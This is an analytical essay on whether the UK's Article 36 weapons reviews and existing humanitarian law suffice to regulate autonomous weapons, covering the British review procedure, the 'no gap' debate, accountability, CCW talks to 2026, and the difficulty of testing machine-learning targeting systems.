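# Whether UK weapons reviews and existing humanitarian law are enough to regulate autonomous weapons

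## What Article 36 requires and how the UK reviews its weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of hostilities to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United Kingdom argues that these checks and the rest of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law governing how parties to an armed conflict may fight) are enough to regulate autonomous weapons without a new treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL, has called for new binding rules since 2021. Other critics doubt that a lawyer can judge a targeting system that has learned to recognise its targets from data.

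### Autonomous weapons and the rules on attacks

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, explains that sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and the system compares the reading with a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target, and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will come. The definition includes weapons that do not use artificial intelligence, such as landmines.

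Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system is a more elaborate example already in service. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026) describes how it identifies an incoming missile or mortar round, predicts whether the round will hit a populated area, works out when it can intercept without dangerous debris, makes the final decision to fire, and corrects the interceptor's path in flight. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically aim the autonomous weapons now in use at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are relaxing these practices.

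The UK has no official definition of autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee urged it in 2023 to adopt one close to the definition above, but the UK Government declined in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It feared that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that a definition based on a system's capabilities would include systems whose controls prevent them from using those capabilities. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive for its own staff, describes an autonomous system as one that takes high-level goals from human operators and can decide on a course of action without depending on their oversight. This description applies to unarmed systems, such as supply trucks, as well as to weapons.

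Three rules of IHL bind the people who plan and launch an attack, whatever weapon they use. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only through its use or intended use. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions require feasible care to avoid civilian harm. The UK Government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (2024) quotes the British military manual's requirement that commanders choose the weapon or tactic that will cause "the least incidental damage commensurate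 with military success", taking into account factors such as the accuracy of their weapons, the weather, the time of day and how close civilians are.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a market. The truck is a lawful target, but whether the attack is lawful depends on how many people are in the market, how much the ammunition matters, and whether the commander could wait until nightfall or use a smaller warhead. The people who review a weapon years before it is used cannot know these things.

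### What the article requires

Article 36 nevertheless requires states to review weapons at that earlier time. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare", a state must determine whether using it would always or sometimes break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

The list of stages means that the duty applies in peacetime and starts while a weapon is still under study. Both the state that designs a missile and a state that later buys it must review it. Buchan reads "new" to include existing weapons that have been materially changed. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require a new review, but altering defensive software to pursue an enemy onto the enemy's own networks does. Buchan also argues that a state must review an unchanged weapon when the state's legal obligations change.

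The phrase "weapon, means or method" covers a broad range of things. A weapon is an instrument for attacks, and many states include the whole system around it; the Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile must consider its targeting sensor. "Means" includes equipment that injures nobody but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan classes the Israeli programs Lavender and Gospel as means. They search intelligence data and propose people and buildings as targets, and although human officers make the final decisions, the output influences whom the force attacks. A "method" is a settled way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms, not a unit's tactics on a given day. The breadth matters in practice because the United States, which is outside the Protocol and conducts reviews as a matter of policy, reviews only weapons and weapon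 systems.

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field the weapon if every use would be unlawful, but if only some uses would be unlawful, it can keep the weapon and attach conditions. Reviewers also need to know law beyond IHL, since any treaty or customary rule that binds their state may count, and results can therefore differ between states. The UK has joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so a cluster shell would fail a British review even if an ally outside those treaties could lawfully stock it.

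Lawyers distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Treaties ban some weapons by name, including biological and chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Others are unlawful under general rules because they cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. According to the ICRC, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. A rifle is lawful under all of these rules, but a soldier who fires it at civilians still breaks the law.

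A weapons review can determine whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, but not whether each later attack will be lawful, as the ammunition truck example shows. The UK Government, following the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, accepts that a review evaluates the weapon's normal use. Reviewers can also forbid use in settings where they foresee problems, such as a crowded city, but commanders still have to judge each attack. NATO's targeting doctrine, which the government quotes in the same report, demands a legal assessment before any engagement. A lot therefore depends on what the reviewers took "normal use" to be. A gun that shoots down missiles from a warship on the open sea has a different normal use when it guards a city airport, so its approval for use at sea gives commanders little guidance on using it at the airport.

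Article 36 does not prescribe a method or format for the review, require states to publish it, or set up an outside body to check the result. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some states proposed during the drafting that an international mechanism assess new weapons, but the idea found little support and the conference settled on national reviews. The experts who prepared the talks were already discussing an automated battlefield on which soldiers would matter less and less.

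Most countries do not appear to review their weapons, and those that do mostly keep the reviews secret. Buchan cites a 2019 count that identified fewer than twenty countries that conduct them, while the Protocol has more than 170 parties. A few more may conduct reviews in secret, but hardly enough to account for the difference. The UK is therefore one of a minority of countries with a standing procedure, and one of even fewer that have described theirs publicly.

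### The British procedure, step by step

*UK Weapon Reviews*, a short Ministry of Defence paper from March 2016, describes how the UK reviews its weapons. Serving military lawyers do the work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank in Shrivenham. The centre's legal branch has a lawyer from each of the Navy, Army and Air Force, all qualified barristers or solicitors, who normally serve for three years. The centre is outside the command chains of the individual services but is part of the ministry, which also buys the weapons.

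One lawyer follows a new weapon through its development and leads the review. Formal advice comes at three points:

- at Initial Gate, when the ministry commits money to developing a capability;
- at Main Gate, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon;
- when the finished equipment enters service.

Between these points the lawyer stays in constant contact with the procurement team. The ministry's stated reason is that an early warning can save it from spending heavily on something it could never lawfully use.

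The lawyers require all relevant documents as soon as they exist, including test and trial results, which may come from live firing, computer modelling or both. They list what they relied on in the footnotes to their advice. They also draw on ICRC commentary, academic work and investigations by the UN and non-governmental organisations. The lead reviewer then sends a draft to the procurement team, mainly so that the team can check that the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer reviews the work, and both lawyers sign it.

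This division of labour is sensible for a shell or a rifle. The lawyers do not need to be ballistics experts, and Buchan agrees that Article 36 requires legal expertise and a good enough understanding of the weapon to apply it. But the procedure has no separate technical examiner. The second lawyer to sign checks the first lawyer's reasoning, while the facts behind it are supplied and corrected by the people responsible for delivering the weapon. This matters more when a lawyer cannot easily tell from a trial report that something is missing.

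When forces urgently need a new or modified weapon because of events on the battlefield, the lawyers may give their advice orally and write it up in full later. The UK reviews foreign weapons even if an ally has already reviewed them, because states have different obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently.

The lawyers who review a weapon can record limits on how the armed forces may use it, rather than simply approving or rejecting it. They can also conclude that Article 36 does not apply, as may be the case for a new tactical radio. They then write what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a "non-review", which puts the decision and the reasons for it on the government's files. The ministry undertakes to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. It also undertakes to consider whether new equipment changes the platform that carries it so much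 that the platform needs its own review.

The paper's most important passage for autonomous weapons lists what the ministry counts as a "means or method of warfare". The list includes "software used for processing target data", along with hardware such as weapon sights and devices that find targets or mark them with lasers. The wording, which dates from 2016, makes no exception for machine-learning software, and it also covers programs that only recommend targets to a human operator. In principle at least, a machine-learning targeting system cannot avoid British review on the ground that it is code and not a weapon, though what reviewers could find out about it is a harder question.

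The public cannot see what the reviews find, because they deal with classified material on how weapons perform. The ministry warns that national security will always limit openness. It has shared its practice, notably by holding an international forum on weapons reviews in 2015, where fourteen states compared procedures, and a second in 2016. Outsiders can therefore assess the design of the British system, but they have no comparable way to tell how thorough a particular review was, or how often the lawyers have restricted or rejected a weapon.

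### What has changed since 2016

The UK Ministry of Defence's web page for its paper *UK weapon reviews* (2016) lists no update since the paper was published on 11 March 2016, and some of the paper's terms are out of date. It calls the two procurement decisions Initial Gate and Main Gate, while the UK Government's 2024 voluntary report calls them Outline Business Case and Full Business Case, though the ministry decides the same things at each. The 2024 report is also firmer on urgent purchases, stating that the review must come before the weapon enters service, even if the advice is only oral.

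The report still names the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre as the body responsible for weapons reviews in October 2024, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page says the centre had become Defence Futures after a reorganisation that July. The legal team moved to the new organisation and continued to review new weapons. The ministry has since restructured Defence Futures as Defence Futures and Force Design.

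The UK has no separate legal review for weapons that use artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI tells project teams to take legal advice from the very beginning, through existing channels. In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the UK Government described reviews as an iterative process and one part of a wider system of controls that includes testing, operator training and rules for targeting. It also worded the trigger for a repeat review slightly differently. Under the 2016 paper, "any change" in use or capability leads to a repeat review, while under the 2024 reply one is appropriate when an update brings "material changes" to the nature of the system. The government did not present this as a new policy, and may only have been describing what its lawyers already did. The difference in wording would seldom matter for a missile, but it matters more for software that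 is updated often, because someone has to decide each time whether the change was material.

The UK Government's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), a submission to the United Nations dated 26 May 2026, still refers to the 2016 paper for the UK's weapons review process. It also refers to the government's 2024 promise to adapt that process to AI.

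## The UK argument that existing law leaves no gap

The UK made its case most directly in Geneva in 2023, before the Group of Governmental Experts. This group drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Many delegations wanted new binding rules. The United Kingdom replied: "There is no gap in the application of IHL in respect to AWS", meaning autonomous weapon systems. It set out a fuller version in 2024, in the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. The argument has six premises:

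1. IHL covers every weapon, whatever its technology.
2. Article 36 obliges states to check new weapons before they use them.
3. Nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.
4. "Context-appropriate human involvement", the UK's phrase for a human role that varies with the weapon and the situation, keeps the use of autonomous weapons lawful.
5. Autonomy may help armed forces comply with the law.
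6. New rules would have to bind the countries that build these weapons, so those countries must take part in negotiating them.

A "gap" can mean that no rule applies to a weapon, or that rules apply but states disagree about what they require. The argument is mostly about the second meaning, and few critics claim that no rule applies. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the record of a House of Lords hearing on 23 March, the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds agrees that existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and already prohibits some of them.

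### Are the general rules clear enough?

The UK regards generality as the main strength of IHL because the law regulates how people fight and what their weapons do, so it does not go out of date when the technology changes. The UK told the Geneva group that states banned blinding lasers because of their effect on people, whereas autonomy is neither a type of weapon nor a type of effect. In its view, a ban on today's technology would soon be obsolete.

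Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, thinks the disagreement among states is evidence of a gap. In *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (2020), he writes that the UK could argue that a commander must limit how long a system searches and over what area, but that other states may not read the same law that way. Elizabeth Minor, also of Article 36, told the Lords inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* that IHL gives no guidance on the duration or area of an individual attack. An officer who fires a shell judges one place at one moment. A munition that searches a whole district for six hours may strike somewhere the officer never considered, after the streets have filled with people. IHL forbids excessive civilian harm in both cases, but it does not specify how long the officer's original judgement remains valid.

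Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, gave the Lords the best defence of the UK position. He largely agrees that existing IHL contains the basic rules, and he doubts that a treaty would be more specific. He said he could list twenty contexts in which appropriate human involvement might mean something different, and a treaty would not spell them out. He also worries that asking for new law means admitting a gap that states could exploit during the years of negotiation. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London agreed that the main difficulty is applying the law, and he feared that a treaty about one type of weapon would distract governments from the AI increasingly used to supply intelligence for ordinary air strikes.

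General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of the UK's Joint Forces Command, said at a hearing on 22 June that it was contradictory to claim both that autonomous weapons cannot comply with IHL and that IHL needs a new treaty to deal with them (the committee's *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). But the claims are compatible, because someone who believes a weapon is already unlawful may still want a treaty if other governments believe it is lawful.

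Hinds said, roughly, that the ICRC took its position because states had talked in the CCW for nearly ten years and still disagreed about what existing law requires. She was also wary of asking them to restate the law by consensus, because they might settle on the least protective version. Tsvetelina van Benthem, then a doctoral candidate in international law at Oxford, preferred clarification to a treaty, partly because a treaty might suggest that the present rules are inadequate. But she told the committee that the UK must go deeper than calling for clarification, or the exercise would become a tool for "discursive procrastination".

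Lubell is right that no treaty could replace detailed military guidance, but some of the disputed points are general enough for a treaty to settle, including whether a commander must always set limits of time and area.

### Whom the reviews protect

The UK's 2024 submission relies on two safeguards in Additional Protocol I: weapons reviews under Article 36 and the duty in Article 82 to make legal advisers available to commanders. Neither provision binds states that are not party to the Protocol. These include the United States, India, Israel and Turkey, which all have large armed forces or substantial arms industries. China and Russia are parties, but that does not mean they conduct reviews. In the 2019 count cited earlier, fewer than twenty countries were known to do so.

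A state that promises not to use unlawful weapons arguably has to check its weapons somehow, even if it has not joined the Protocol. The United States checks its weapons only as a matter of policy, which a government can change more easily than it can leave a treaty.

Because states keep most reviews secret, outsiders cannot tell how much protection even the existing ones provide. They also have trouble finding out how armed forces use a weapon after its review. Hinds told the Lords that states do not always share the extent of their capabilities even with the ICRC. She gave the example of loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. There were signs that forces were using them against people, but she could not tell whether an operator was directing the weapons or they were selecting those targets autonomously. An outsider in that position could not tell whether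 a force was respecting a reviewer's restriction on autonomous use.

Supporters of the UK position could reply that a new treaty would also bind only the states that join it, and that secrecy would persist unless the treaty included inspections. This reply is fair, because patchy reviews undermine the claim that reviews protect everyone but do not show that a new treaty would protect more people.

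### Who answers when a reviewed weapon hits a bus

The United Kingdom holds that the trained operators who use a deployed system, and the commanders above them, are accountable for it. That accountability is difficult to assign when everyone involved has followed their instructions.

Suppose British lawyers approve a munition that searches for armoured vehicles. An operator launches it within the permitted area and time, with no reported fault, and it destroys a bus full of passengers.

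Lubell said the armed forces must investigate such a case. A commander who intended to harm civilians, or knowingly broke the operating instructions, would be responsible, but neither happened here. The cause may be a loose wire, which militaries already know how to deal with, or it may be a flaw in the software's design or a situation new to the system. If investigators cannot explain the strike, Lubell would take the weapon out of use. A commander who kept using it, knowing that it had malfunctioned for unknown reasons, would be accountable for that decision.

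Nobody would therefore probably be criminally responsible for the first bus. Hinds pointed out that most legal systems require intent, and that when a weapon produces a result no human intended, the result cannot be tied to a guilty person. An engineer who had hidden bad test results might face charges, but honest engineers, reviewers and operators would not. Commanders would be in a much weaker legal position after a second bus, because they would have known about the first.

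State responsibility, as van Benthem explained, arises automatically when a state breaks an international obligation, whether or not anyone is convicted. The UK could not disown a strike by its own forces, but it would be responsible only if it had broken a rule. Van Benthem told the Lords that there is real uncertainty about the rules, including whether a party can violate the ban on attacking civilians through recklessness or only intentionally. If the ban requires intent, the UK did not break it by hitting the bus, although poor testing or a careless launch might have breached the duty to take precautions. If recklessness is enough, whether the UK broke the ban depends on what the ministry knew about the risk. Hinds added that even an attack that causes excessive civilian harm can be lawful if the commander judged it reasonably and in good faith on the information available.

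The passengers' families or their government would then need somewhere to bring the case. Van Benthem noted that the UK has accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, while China and Russia have not. States can also respond with sanctions or public criticism. She described these as ways to "get" compliance, and Deverell corrected "get" to "seek".

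The UK could reasonably answer that the same is true of an ordinary missile that goes astray. IHL has never guaranteed a culprit for every civilian death, and the uncertainty about recklessness is older than autonomous weapons. But this answer also shows that the third premise only rules out blaming the machine. It remains possible that no person or state is legally responsible for what happened to the bus. That outcome may become more common if armed forces use more systems whose errors investigators cannot explain. Hinds mentioned a remedy proposed by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, which is to deem particular developers or users responsible in advance. She left open whether soldiers would accept this as fair.

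### Is human involvement a legal requirement or a British policy?

In its 2024 submission, the UK says human involvement must always be enough to satisfy "our policies, ethical principles and obligations under IHL". This wording does not specify whether national policy or international law requires that involvement. Deverell, who thinks current law can be sufficient, told the committee that IHL does not explicitly require human control. Van Benthem said the term human control does not specifically appear in the law of armed conflict, which instead imposes particular duties that call for different kinds of judgement.

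The UK argument is weakest on whether IHL requires human involvement. If it does, the UK has a good reason to get other states to agree to that in writing. If it does not, the UK's main safeguard is a British policy that a later government could abandon and that other countries never adopted. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia also argued at a CCW meeting in September 2026 that IHL fully applies and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. Russia agreed that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

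The UK has not explained in any detail what its own phrase requires. Minor's evidence to the Lords included questions that the organisation Article 36 had already put to the government. One was whether a weapon is acceptable if its users know what it is meant to hit but not which physical features it will treat as a target, as can happen with a neural network. Another concerned systems that can change those features after activation without a person certifying the change. Lubell, though more sympathetic to the government, was not convinced that it was doing enough to work out what the phrase means in particular contexts.

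The vagueness also affects the UK's promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defines as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Whether a weapon breaks the promise depends on what the government considers appropriate. In an April 2024 Lords debate, a peer made the related complaint that without a definition of autonomous weapons, the UK can assert that it has no fully autonomous ones (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

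Moyes nevertheless found most of a workable rule scattered through British statements. The UK had said that people can control a system by limiting its target profiles, where and when it operates, and how many times it can apply force. It had also said that operators must be able to understand how the system works. He thought that many states could unite around these ideas if the UK collected them in one place and stopped adding assurances that existing law is sufficient. Moyes wrote this in 2020, but the UK still emphasised human control and repeated those assurances in its 2024 submission.

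### Could autonomy improve compliance?

The UK expects autonomous systems to protect civilians by giving commanders better evidence and analysis sooner. Murray thought this possible because machines are not affected by fatigue, adrenaline or a desire for revenge. AI could also model how a strike would affect a building. Deverell complained that people tend to compare new weapons with perfection instead of with the mistakes soldiers make now.

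But when a peer asked for specific examples of autonomous weapons improving compliance, Hinds said she could not give any. Software that predicts blast damage can help a human commander without choosing the target. Precision comes from better guidance, which a remotely piloted weapon can also have. An autonomous weapon is less precise in one respect, because its user selects a general category of target rather than a particular one. Lubell added that earlier precision weapons reduced the expected civilian harm enough to make some previously disproportionate strikes lawful, so a few people died in attacks that nobody would otherwise have launched.

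In a 2021 letter to campaigners, the Ministry of Defence cited the hope of better compliance as an argument against a treaty. It called a binding instrument that hampered legitimate technology "counterproductive". UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, asked the ministry to publish any research on how a treaty would affect technology that protects civilians, and pointed out that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons need not stop such technology. Much of the benefit Murray described comes from tools that advise commanders, and a treaty on weapons that select their own targets could exclude those tools.

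### Do the countries that build the weapons have to agree?

The UK wants any new rules to come from all the countries that are developing autonomous weapons or are likely to, so it values the CCW's consensus rule. That rule also lets any one of those countries block an agreement. In the April 2024 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister rejected a swift international instrument as "a gift to our adversaries" and warned that states which ignore the law could use a definition to constrain those that obey it.

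When a peer raised the prospect of a war with Russia, Hinds answered this objection by saying that the UK already obeys IHL whether or not its enemy does. Treaty rules can also develop into customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. Minor argued that if governments wait for the major powers, the states already using autonomous weapons will set the norms through their own practice. UNA-UK recalled that the UK at first disagreed with moving the talks on landmines and cluster munitions to another forum, but later joined both processes and signed the treaties.

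Those treaties show that the UK can accept weapons bans without the agreement of every major power, but they are weaker evidence that the major powers would follow. Van Benthem doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons would draw them in over time, because they are investing so heavily in the technology. Deverell did not expect states to accept in another forum what they had refused in the CCW. Both may well be right, but a treaty can be needed even if it is hard to obtain. This premise therefore supports the UK's choice of forum more than its claim that there is no gap.

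### The UK position from 2021 to 2026

In 2023 the UK still opposed a treaty, but it sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in Geneva with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Van Benthem described their two-tier approach, under which weapons that cannot comply with IHL are prohibited and states should regulate the rest. The sponsors presented this as an application of existing law. The draft also defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by the operator. Minor quoted this working definition in her evidence to the Lords. Although the UK had sponsored this definition, in 2024 it refused to adopt an official one at home.

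A 2025 version of the articles had eleven sponsors, of which Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were new, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, criticised the original sponsors for examining how existing law applies while opposing a new legal instrument that would codify the answers.

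In September 2024, two months after Labour came to power, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told the UN General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law has no gap, unless he meant practical standards rather than law. His ministers did not announce a change of policy. Asked in June 2025 whether regulation was adequate, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, promised that the UK would comply with the relevant regulatory framework and international humanitarian law, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief.

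Meanwhile the expert group was working on its "rolling text", a series of drafts setting out elements of an instrument. The group had not decided whether the instrument would be legally binding. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The organisation Article 36 noted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the UK had not joined the statement, though France, Germany and fourteen other NATO members had. None of the other sponsors of the draft articles had joined either, so the UK was staying with its usual partners on this issue.

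Two months later, the United Kingdom's *General exchange of views* (2025), a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, called the same text the group's "best opportunity" to fulfil its mandate. But the UK supported the text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" and did not mention negotiations. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty was similarly cautious that month, telling Parliament that the UK hoped to encourage agreement on "appropriate norms and standards" (Doughty, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025).

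By September 2026, support for negotiations based on the text had grown to 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At the United Nations meeting that followed, the UK welcomed the report and looked forward to a new mandate that would build on it, but did not say whether the group should use that mandate to negotiate or whether the result should be binding. Austria insisted on a mandate to negotiate and argued that further deliberation would resolve nothing. In November, the CCW's review conference agreed to more talks without deciding whether future measures would be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

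The UK neither repeated nor withdrew its "no gap" claim in its November 2025 paper or its September 2026 statement, so the claim is best treated as still official policy, though the UK now gives it less prominence. The UK can support the rolling text without contradicting the claim, because a government can help write down rules it believes already exist. It would have to abandon the claim only if it accepted that an autonomous weapon needs a legal limit that IHL does not already impose.

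## Whether a legal review can judge a machine-learning targeting system

Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell can rely on physics. Engineers fire a few dozen rounds, measure where they land and how far the fragments fly, and calculate what the shell will do in other places and weather. A machine-learning targeting system does not allow the same calculation. Its developers show a program thousands of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without anyone writing a rule that describes a tank. How well the system works depends on the pictures the developers used, how closely the battlefield resembles them, and any later retraining.

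Reviewers of ordinary software can ask engineers to point to the code that carries out each requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, that engineers often cannot do this for machine learning, and that it can be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person would understand. The directive relies on testing because engineers who cannot explain a decision can still measure how often the system is wrong. Buchan objects that without an explanation, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". For instance, a recogniser that had learned to spot the churned mud around tanks would do well in every trial on soft ground but fail on tarmac.

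The ministry's approach is defensible. Doctors prescribe some drugs because they did well in trials, although nobody fully understands how they work. But under this approach, a review of a machine-learning system can only be as good as the tests it relies on.

### What an error rate means in the field

Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. It scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It flags 95 of the military vehicles and 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so only about 32% of the vehicles it flags are military. The table shows how this share changes with the mix of vehicles.

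| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The recogniser is equally accurate in every row, but most of the vehicles it hits would be military near a front line and civilian on a motorway. The two scores are therefore not enough to justify approval. The approval also has to specify the conditions of use, including the rough mix of military and civilian vehicles that users should expect.

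IHL sets no numerical threshold against which reviewers could judge the 84%, though few would let a weapon fire by itself if two in three of its targets were civilian. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible varies. The Exeter academics Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, contrast a headquarters that picks the time of its strike with a patrol returning fire in an ambush. The headquarters must be more certain. But they note that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, although a programmer has to enter a number.

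### When the battlefield differs from the tests

The figures in the table hold only if the recogniser's error rates stay the same everywhere. They may change when forces use a system in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained and tested it, a problem called distribution shift. If snow tripled the rate of false flags to 6%, the share of military vehicles in the first row would fall from 32% to about 14%. An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Buchan describes how someone could alter the appearance of a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport.

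Those who think a legal review can judge a machine-learning targeting system would restrict the system to conditions in which it has been shown to work. JSP 936 calls these conditions the "operational design domain". Project teams must define them, test the system up to their limits, and show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside them. They must also constrain the system's behaviour, for example by area or time, and monitor its surroundings during use.

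Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can turn these findings into a checklist for commanders. If developers cannot show that a system is predictable enough, Buchan would have reviewers confine it to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If none of these restrictions is possible or sufficient, the state cannot deploy the system.

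This works for conditions that a commander can observe. A commander can see that it is snowing, but may not know the mix of traffic on a road, which can change within an hour as families flee a town. A checklist would therefore protect civilians better if it relied on things that change slowly, such as a stretch of open sea, rather than on an estimate of who is on the road. The ministry also acknowledges that AI can make errors inside its approved domain.

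### How many tests are enough

In the first row of the table, the recogniser would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, instead of 1 in 50, for nine in ten of its targets to be military. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, its developers would need about 3,000 independent tests on civilian vehicles without an error. This is because, if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* tests without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests. If the recogniser made one mistake, the developers would need about 4,700 tests in total.

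The tests also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames of the same lorry are closer to one test than to 3,000. The result is valid only for the conditions the testers sampled. The ministry would need about 18,000 tests to get equal assurance for desert, forest and city, each by day and by night.

Collecting enough images of ordinary traffic is manageable, since a drone above a busy road could film several thousand vehicles in a day. Images from a war are much harder to obtain. The UK Government's reply to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons reprints the committee's finding that real-world data for training autonomous weapons are limited in quantity and quality. Images of rare events are harder still to collect. A system that attacks people has to recognise a soldier who is surrendering, and nobody can film thousands of genuine surrenders under fire.

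Simulated pictures can fill some of the gaps, but the ministry warns that AI may respond to features that people do not notice, so a picture that looks realistic to an engineer may still be a poor test. JSP 936 also requires developers to keep separate data for training, testing and verification. A different team uses the verification data and should collect it independently where possible. This guards against a system that has merely adapted to the test pictures.

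JSP 936 also suggests working around the missing legal threshold by showing that the AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. This is a sensible minimum, but it would require measuring how often soldiers misidentify vehicles in the same conditions. The comparison also would not settle whether the soldiers' error rate was acceptable.

### Retraining after approval

Developers may retrain a recogniser and install the new version, or they may let it keep learning while forces use it. Retraining can damage abilities the system already had, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A recogniser retrained to cope with snow might perform worse in the desert. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to test both the old and the new behaviour after an update.

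Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous weapon needs a new legal review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, and rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously. Australia's official guide extends reviews across the whole life of an autonomous weapon, and Buchan lists the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders among those who favour continuous review. The two positions may differ less in practice than they seem to, because engineers often cannot tell whether a change to a learned system was material until they have retested it. Even Buchan's approach therefore requires them to test every version. Lawyers could then review the weapon again only when the results fall outside the limits they had approved.

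That arrangement does not work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because within days it may no longer be the system the lawyers approved. Reviewers could insist that forces switch off learning during operations and install only tested versions. These restrictions would make the system less able to adapt, and that ability may be the reason for buying it. Without them, though, it is hard to see what a reviewer would be approving.

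### Software that only recommends targets

Buchan thinks that Article 36 covers programs that propose targets to human officers. Klaudia Klonowska, another legal scholar whom Buchan cites, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that such programs are at least methods of warfare. Sari and Evans disagree, arguing that software that merely informs a commander's decision is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. They think it could count as a method, though, if other forces struck the targets it nominated without anyone making a further decision.

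The UK's 2016 paper uses the broader reading. Under the narrower one, a state could exclude from legal review a program that influences hundreds of strikes, because an officer approves each strike.

How much the officer helps depends on how well they check the flags. In the first row of the table, an officer who rejected nine in ten of the false flags and passed every correct one would leave about 20 civilian vehicles among 115 targets, while an officer who approved every flag would leave all 198 civilian vehicles on the list.

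Sari and Evans show that the classification matters less to the commander than to the reviewer. They analyse a fictional case from a set of AI ethics cards that the government's defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander launches an urgent strike recommended by an AI system, but the system's information about civilian movements is flawed and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The commander could have relied on the system if there were good grounds, such as other people's tests, to believe that it met the law's standards. Without such grounds, staff would have had to recheck the intelligence by hand, which would have removed much of the benefit of using the system. Sari and Evans conclude that a commander who had no such grounds and did not have the intelligence rechecked almost certainly broke the law.

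Someone therefore has to do much of the work of a review even if Article 36 does not require one. The paper *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly argues that armed forces should build legality into such systems throughout their life cycle, through the Article 36 process and beyond it.

### Lawyers who depend on engineers

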